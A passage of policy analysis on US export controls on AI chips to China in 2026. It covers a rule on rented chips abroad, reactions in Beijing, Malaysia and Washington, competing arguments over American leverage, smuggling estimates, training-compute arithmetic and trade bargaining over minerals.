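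The Malaysian company has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if it wants to keep renting out the 1,000 chips that the tenant already uses. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions" under the rule, but the chips would still work. A data-centre company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips therefore has a stronger reason to comply than one that is content to earn what it can from its existing chips.

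The legal status of rentals from before the rule is also somewhat uncertain. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS makes "contestable" claims in the rule about the status of past data-centre projects that served Chinese companies remotely. A company that relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 may therefore have to defend arrangements it believed were lawful.

### Reactions in China, Southeast Asia and Washington

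China's government objected the next day. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for talks, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry said what it would do.

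Beijing had spent most of the year keeping Nvidia chips out of the mainland, but its anger at losing access to them elsewhere suggests that officials were content for companies to use American chips abroad, as they had been with Hong Kong. China's government usually protests US export controls, though, so the statements alone are weak evidence that it considers the loss serious.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centres should comply with US AI chip rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The same article puts investment in the country's data centres since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. On 24 November the government advised operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on the US blacklist, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links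 with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company in the data-centre business, fell by as much as 19.35% on 17 November. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that the industry already faced doubts about its financing and returns, and describes projects that depend on Chinese demand as the most exposed. Investors evidently thought Chinese tenants mattered to the Malaysian market, but one day's trading doesn't show how many projects depend on them.

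Alibaba warned on 19 November that the rule could affect some of its plans to build data centres around the world, and said it was still assessing the consequences (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Its capital expenditure in the quarter to September had risen 60% from a year earlier, to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion).

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Some members of Congress want to go further. The House has passed a bill from Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access itself. A law would give the restriction a firmer basis than the rule, which a later administration could withdraw. Tang describes Senate proposals that would let Congress review licences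 for AI chip sales to China, have the Commerce Department track exported chips, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match US limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

### Can domestic chips replace the rented ones?

The rule tests the claim that the H200 came too late. If losing rented chips holds back Chinese AI companies, Chinese chips had not replaced Nvidia's, whatever their share of sales inside China. If the companies carry on much as before, the claim becomes more convincing. Brookings considers the rentals marginal, which implies that the rule should do little damage.

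The first evidence came on 2 December, when Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic alternatives. This supports both sides to some extent. The companies would be unlikely to move the money if domestic chips were useless to them. But they had planned to spend it on Nvidia even though Chinese suppliers already made most of the AI chips sold in China, and they changed their plans only after Washington intervened.

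Huawei could not meet existing demand in 2026, mainly because it was short of memory, so some of the extra spending may raise the price of Ascend chips before it increases supply. Higher prices and longer waits for domestic chips would suggest that the rented Nvidia chips had mattered, as would delays to new Chinese models, particularly those that need a lot of pre-training.

If little changes, it may be because BIS licensed most of the rentals, tenants spread their inference over many small sites, or some data centres ignored the deadline. In any of those cases Chinese companies would still be using Nvidia chips, so their success would be little evidence about Huawei's chips. Nvidia announced a halt to H200 shipments the day after BIS filed the rule, which makes it harder to tell whether any slowdown came from losing the rentals or the H200s. The number of licences BIS grants before 17 February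 2027 will be the most useful early figure, if the agency publishes it.

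## What leverage the United States has left: the competing arguments

The November rule on rented chips makes sense only if Washington can still slow Chinese AI by withholding chips. Brookings had argued in June that it no longer can. Nvidia wants to keep selling, and some defenders of export controls want to sell China no AI chips at all. They disagree partly because leverage can mean at least four things:

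- denying China computing power, so that its companies train and run fewer AI models
- keeping Chinese developers on an American platform, so that they go on needing Nvidia's chips and CUDA
- controlling what chip factories need, such as lithography machines
- having something to trade in negotiations

Washington cannot use all four forms of leverage at once. Withholding a chip does nothing to keep developers on CUDA, and Washington can trade away only the controls it is willing to give up.

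### Brookings: the market is lost for good

Brookings gives four reasons why Beijing refuses American chips and will go on refusing them.

One argument is that Chinese officials would rather have a strong chip industry later than the best AI models now, as they once put UnionPay's growth ahead of better card payments. China lost a World Trade Organization case over foreign card companies in 2012 and agreed to open the market, yet Mastercard waited eight years for a licence and Visa was still waiting in June 2026. If Nvidia gets the same treatment, Beijing will let it back in once Huawei no longer needs protection, when access to Nvidia's chips would matter least. The best reply is that delay does more harm in AI. Chinese shoppers could manage with a worse card network, but ByteDance and Alibaba compete with American AI companies and fall behind when they run short of chips. Beijing's plan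 in July to admit some H200s for training suggests that officials recognise this harm.

Brookings's strongest argument is probably that Beijing learned from the H20 not to rely on American supply. Washington could answer this only with a commitment that a later president or Congress could not easily break, and it has done the opposite. A Chinese company that planned around the H200 in August would have lost its supplier in November without an explanation.

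The claim that Chinese companies do not need American chips is weaker. Brookings cites V4 and LogicFolding, but much of V4's training probably ran on Nvidia hardware, and Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend before 2030. Licence applications also suggest that Chinese companies want American chips. Exporters applied to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). If all of them were as powerful as the H200, they would provide nearly four times the computing power of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Applications can overstate demand, but these would have to overstate it enormously to be consistent with Brookings' claim. The claim also conflicts with the payment-card comparison, because keeping out chips that nobody needs would be no sacrifice.

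Brookings thinks that Beijing measures success in AI more by how widely people use it than by who has the best model. China generates over twice as much electricity as the United States, and by some estimates Chinese models cost about a sixth as much per token as American ones. A model a few months behind the best may be good enough for a factory or a bank. But wide use requires many chips, and DeepSeek's higher prices during office hours suggest that chips may already be scarce.

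These reasons make a good case that Nvidia will not dominate China again, but they have much less bearing on the other kinds of leverage. Brookings itself attributes the months-long lag of Chinese models to a shortage of computing power caused by export controls, which is what supporters of denial say the controls achieve. Brookings also stated that American companies had "exactly zero" market share, but Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October.

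### The case for selling older chips

Jensen Huang said on a podcast in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reports. He resigned as chief executive in November but was back in the post by 3 December, when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he argued that the United States does best "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He also said that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.

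Selling China the H200 while withholding Blackwell would satisfy both principles. Chinese engineers would keep writing programs for CUDA. Huawei would have fewer customers, which would leave it with less money to develop new chips and fewer people finding faults in CANN. Chinese companies would also be using hardware two generations old. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument about the H20 in 2025.

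In *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, Hsu (2026), a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute in Washington, supports the H200 decision for a different reason. Hsu thinks withholding individual chips matters less than it once did, and that data centres, power supply and speed of deployment will now decide the competition.

Chinese developers' habits support the idea that a platform can keep them. Epoch AI looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. V4's training and Beijing's exception for H200s also support the idea. Paul Triolo, quoted by Brookings, wrote that large H200 purchases could slow the adoption of Chinese chips and "reintroduce a dependency on a U.S.-controlled technology platform". Beijing's behaviour may be the best evidence. Lutnick said in May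 that Beijing was blocking purchases to keep investment "focused on their own domestic industry", according to The Next Web. Chinese officials would have less reason to keep the H200 out if they thought it couldn't harm Huawei.

H20 sales are the main evidence against the argument that selling the H200 in China would hurt Huawei. Chinese companies bought about a million H20s in 2024, yet Huawei's output rose from about 200,000 Ascend chips that year to about 800,000 in 2025. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, H200 sales would take few orders from it, so any damage would come later.

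Dependence is also difficult to use as leverage. It gives Washington power only if Washington might cut off the supply, and each cut-off leads Chinese companies to reduce their dependence. The H20 ban had that effect in 2025. The November rule may do the same abroad, where Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are already moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips. Chinese developers still depend on Nvidia's platform for training, but Washington cannot increase that dependence by offering chips that Beijing refuses to admit.

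### The case for selling nothing

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is a prominent defender of controls. He worked on technology at the National Security Council under Biden, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He thinks Chinese chipmakers produce so little that American sales would fill most of the gap.

In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire estimated the effect of the January rule. Analysts thought Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, so the 50% cap would allow about a million for China. Those chips would raise the computing power China installed in 2026 by 250% over what domestic chips alone would provide. Applying the same formula to Blackwell could allow 2.5 million GB300 chips and raise the computing power installed in 2027 by over 1,000%. McGuire therefore wants to deny China all AI chips.

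The 250% figure implies that China would install domestic chips equal to only 400,000 H200s in 2026. Later estimates are higher:

| Domestic chips installed in 2026, in H200s | Increase from a million H200s |
|---|---|
| 400,000, implied by McGuire's figure | 250% |
| 630,000–675,000, Huawei without the 950DT | 148–159% |
| 880,000, Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei | 114% |

Counting chips from Cambricon, Alibaba and others would lower the increase further. McGuire's figure now looks about twice as high as it should be, but even a doubling of China's new computing power would be very large.

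A better objection is that an American refusal to license the chips would have changed little on the mainland in 2026, because Beijing was already keeping them out. BIS licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, while Beijing was reportedly considering fewer than 200,000 H200s. Tencent and its subsidiaries alone had American permission for 150,000 chips, according to Inquisitr.

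Supporters of denial point out that a standing licence lets Beijing choose when to buy, so it can admit H200s for training while Chinese chips are too weak and shut them out once Huawei needs the customers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in July that easing the shortage gives China time to move fully to its own chips (FDD, 2026). Beijing's plan for a limited number of training chips fits this argument better than it fits the hope that sales would make China dependent.

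Smuggling is a more awkward problem for denial. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.7 kilowatts per H200, including cooling, that would be about 880,000 chips, equal to Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total 2026 output.

Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of that could be ordinary servers, which are legal. But imports through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000–450,000 each, and Nanos and colleagues point out that only AI servers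 cost that much. They put the value of these imports at $11 billion or more in 2026, over three times Nvidia's licensed H200 sales to China in the two quarters to October. The total is uncertain because an average price cannot identify individual chips, but the error would have to be large for the leak to be unimportant.

In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) draws the opposite lesson, that Washington has never properly enforced its controls. McGuire points to Megaspeed, the Singapore supplier. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and no customers, then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars of AI chips. Exporters needed no licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper. US rules also still allow sales of AI chips to Chinese companies inside the United States. Huang told senators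 that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

If the controls leaked this badly, Chinese progress under them is weak evidence that strict denial would fail, and no evidence that it would succeed. Sellers also have a strong reason to look for new routes, because buyers are willing to pay smugglers' prices.

### What a large training run needs

The effect of a shortage is easier to judge with a definite job in mind. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, about ten times what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. The time it takes is:

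time = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved)

For 10,000 H200s at 40% of their peak:

1. 10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 3.96 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.
2. 10²⁶ ÷ 3.96 × 10¹⁸ = 25.3 million seconds, or about 290 days.

| Chips | Share of peak speed | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 757 H200s, the most a Chinese company can rent abroad without a US licence | 40% | 10.6 years |
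| 10,000 H200s | 40% | 290 days |
| 100,000 H200s | 40% | 29 days |
| 10,000 Ascend 910Cs | 34% | 450 days |
| 100,000 Ascend 910Cs | 34% | 45 days |

The Shenzhen team reached 34% with the 910C on 1,000 chips. A cluster a hundred times larger would probably do worse. At 20%, 100,000 of the chips would need 77 days.

Export policy, then, can matter a great deal to an individual company, and the best numerical support for denial is the difference in how long such a run would take. It would take most of a year on the 10,000 H200s that ByteDance reportedly received in August, but only a month on 100,000, so the company could correct its mistakes and try again.

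Denying chips to China cannot prevent the country as a whole from doing such a run. The 100,000 910Cs would fill only about a quarter of the CloudMatrix systems that Huawei has deployed. China's entire stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, equal to roughly 2 million H100s, could do 250 such runs a year if used for nothing else. Many competing companies own those chips and use them to serve customers, but Beijing could probably bring enough of them together for one project it considered important.

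Denial would still work if the best models needed far more than 10²⁶ operations to train, as many people assumed, but some apparently needed less. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American AI company Anthropic, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. "In many cases they used considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, which adds that the figure includes post-training. One reply points out that the statement does not rule out the largest Claude models having used more.

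This badly weakens the claim that China lacks the chips to train a leading model. If 10²⁶ operations are enough, a Chinese company with 100,000 H200s or Ascends can train one in weeks. But it may lack Anthropic's methods. If its own methods needed four times as much computing for the same result, the run would take 117 days on 100,000 H200s, or more than three years on 10,000. However, the company can improve its methods without an export licence, and its engineers can learn better ones from published papers or from colleagues who change jobs.

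The figure covers only the training of finished models. Researchers also need chips to test ideas, most of which fail, and Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies need more chips to run the models for customers. A shortage would limit how many ideas Chinese companies can test and how many people they can serve, even if it does not stop them from training a strong model.

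How valuable that is to Washington depends largely on whether a few months' lead matters. Brookings doubts that it does for ordinary business. It may matter more in security, because a government with the better model for a few months could find weaknesses in other countries' systems before they repair them. The day before Huang's Senate testimony, the US National Security Agency and large technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because of advances in AI, according to the introduction to McGuire's interview. On 30 November Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cited a CNBC report that tighter chip controls could help widen the gap between American and Chinese models through 2027. Chinese analysts in the same article expected the controls to restrict access to advanced computing power and speed up the move to domestic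 chips. Both effects are likely, and the restriction would come first.

### Controlling what chip factories need

Controls on chipmaking equipment affect how many chips Huawei can make for itself, whether or not Beijing wants American AI chips. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire told a House subcommittee that controls on this equipment and on advanced chips are among Washington's most powerful tools in its technological competition with China.

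The best evidence for this is that Huawei ran short of memory and could not meet demand for its Ascend chips, which SMIC has to make without EUV machines. DeepSeek's experience with V4 also supports the argument indirectly, because its engineers solved many of the software problems but the company still could not buy enough chips.

McGuire expects Congress to tighten these controls by the end of 2026 with the MATCH Act, which would ban exports to China of all ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines. SMIC uses these machines in place of EUV. They put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer so that the light can draw finer lines. SMIC would keep the machines it already has, so the ban would slow the growth of Chinese production more than it would reduce current output.

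The best objection is that equipment controls may do for Chinese toolmakers what chip controls did for Huawei, by giving them customers who cannot buy elsewhere. Brookings points to Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone of 2023, for which SMIC made a 7-nanometre processor four years after Washington cut Huawei off. The achievement surprised many people, but three years later SMIC has still not caught up with TSMC, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines before 2030. An EUV machine is much harder to replace than a chip design because it depends on mirrors, light sources and control systems that very few companies can make.

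These controls are the strongest leverage Washington has left, at least for the rest of the 2020s, although they require allied governments' cooperation and stockpiling can delay their effect, as it did with memory. They limit what China can do, but there is much less evidence that they influence Beijing's decisions.

### What Washington and Beijing have traded

A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne describes the H200 licences as an agreement "negotiated by Washington and Beijing". That would be strange, since Beijing then refused the chips for most of a year. Technopolis News attributes the agreement to Huang and Trump, which fits Beijing's behaviour better.

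Chips figured surprisingly little in the leaders' meetings:

| Meeting | Chips and export controls | Minerals |
|---|---|---|
| Busan, South Korea, October 2025 | Washington rolled back a rule on blacklisted companies' affiliates; Trump said Blackwell was not discussed | Beijing deferred controls on rare earths |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Not a major topic, according to the US trade representative | Earlier suspension still in place |
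| Shenzhen, November 2026 | New rule on rented chips three days earlier; no agreement | Suspension of another export ban about to expire |

At Busan, Washington urgently wanted access to China's rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside electric motors, missiles and many other products. China dominates the refining of these metals, and it agreed to defer its new export controls on them, according to The Soufan Center (2025), a New York research organisation. Washington reversed its Affiliates Rule, which the Commerce Department had announced only a month before to stop blacklisted companies from buying through their subsidiaries. The reversal dismayed supporters of controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump touted success of Xi meeting, but what did he actually get*.

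Trump cleared the H200 less than six weeks later. *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*, from the London research institute BISI, argues that China's restrictions on minerals had pushed Washington to soften its position on chips. The timing is consistent with that, and Beijing may have wanted the principle of looser controls more than the chips. But Nvidia had been lobbying for the sales for months, and Washington stood to collect 25% of their value, which is enough to explain the decision without Chinese pressure. The Affiliates Rule is better evidence that Beijing can make Washington give way.

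In May, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls were not a major topic at the talks in Beijing. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found no explicit mention of the main technology disputes in either government's account of the talks. An analyst at the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, thought Beijing would tolerate the existing controls as long as Washington avoided sudden, sweeping new ones. McGuire called the resulting truce on export controls "disastrous" in a collection of expert predictions published by the news site NOTUS.

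The November rule broke with that restraint. Trump and Xi still greeted each other warmly in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS filed the rule. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to keep their trade truce and discussed tariff cuts of about $60 billion. They reached no new agreement on advanced technology or rare earths, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

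Beijing still had ways to respond. Its suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). These are not rare earths, though news reports often group them with rare earths. Manufacturers use gallium in radar and power electronics, germanium in fibre optics and infrared cameras, and antimony in ammunition and flame retardants. The wider trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

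A shortage of minerals can hurt faster than a shortage of AI chips. A motor factory without magnets may have to stop within weeks, whereas Huawei kept making accelerators for more than a year with stockpiled memory. That gives Beijing an advantage in a short dispute. The advantage may shrink over several years, because other countries can open mines and refineries, though doing so is slow and expensive. China would probably take even longer to replace EUV machines.

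Permission to buy H200s has given Washington little leverage. Beijing made no visible concession in return and then declined most of the chips. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an expert comment from April, doubted that controls on chips and hardware alone could stop China from developing advanced AI. Beijing does seem to want an end to new restrictions. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French investment bank Natixis, told China Money Network that stopping the "spiral of additional export controls" was very important for China. A promise not to ban more chipmaking machines might therefore win more concessions from Beijing than another batch of H200s.

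But supporters of denial do not want to trade these controls at all, and Congress may make some of them harder to trade. The AI Overwatch Act, which McGuire also expects to pass by the end of the year, would write the limits on Blackwell sales to China into law for at least 18 months. That would reassure those who fear that Trump will give the chips away, but it would also leave him with less to offer Xi.

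### Would Chinese chips have taken the market anyway?

Chinese suppliers would have won some sales even without the American controls that Brookings blames for the loss of the Chinese market. Beijing's 2017 AI plan had already named hardware as a weakness, so state-funded buyers would probably have favoured domestic suppliers. Alibaba and Baidu also had their own reasons to design chips.

The controls also held back Chinese chips that might have competed with Nvidia's. The clearest example is the BR100, which the Chinese company Biren announced in 2022. It was rated at 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations per second, slightly above the H100's 989, and was reportedly the fastest data-centre chip of its time. Epoch AI explains that Biren could not sell it because US rules cut off its supply of TSMC wafers. Without any controls, including those on Huawei since 2019, Chinese designers could have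 used TSMC's best factories and Korean memory. They would have had better chips and many more of them, but would also have had to compete with an unrestricted Nvidia for customers.

Without American controls or a Chinese decision to keep Nvidia out, most customers would probably have stayed with Nvidia for training. Nvidia already dominated the market, and its software had a twelve-year start on Huawei's. Huawei's Ascend 910B of 2022 cost about a third as much as an H100 and was roughly a third as fast, so buyers had no clear saving to make up for its weaker software. Chinese chips might have won a good part of the inference market, especially inside the companies that designed them, but they seem unlikely to have made up a majority of all sales by 2026.

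Now suppose that Washington had kept its other controls but allowed H200 sales in December 2023, two years earlier than it did. Nvidia had only just announced the chip, so Chinese companies could have bought it from the first shipments in 2024. That year they spent at least $12 billion on H20s. At $37,500 each, the same money would have bought 320,000 H200s, if Nvidia had been able to supply them. Their computing power compares as follows:

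| Chips in 2024 | Number | Equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| H20s that Chinese companies bought | About 1 million | Less than 150,000 |
| H200s for the same money | 320,000 | 320,000 |
| Ascend 910Bs that Huawei made | About 200,000 | About 76,000 |

Beijing would have found it much harder to refuse the H200 then, because Huawei's output was small and Chinese companies were ignoring official advice to avoid even the much weaker H20. Nvidia would probably have sold very large numbers of H200s, and Chinese companies would have trained more models on them.

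It is less clear that earlier sales would have stopped Huawei's rise. Huawei could not have bought Nvidia's best chips even if Washington had let Alibaba buy them, and it was going to make as many Ascend chips as its supplies of dies and memory allowed. Earlier H200 sales might have delayed the work of adapting software to Ascend chips, because fewer companies would have needed to do it. Much would then have depended on whether Washington kept allowing the sales. If it had cut off the H200 in April 2025, as it did the H20, Beijing would have had the same reason to distrust American supply, and Chinese companies would have had several hundred thousand better chips to use while they moved to Huawei's.
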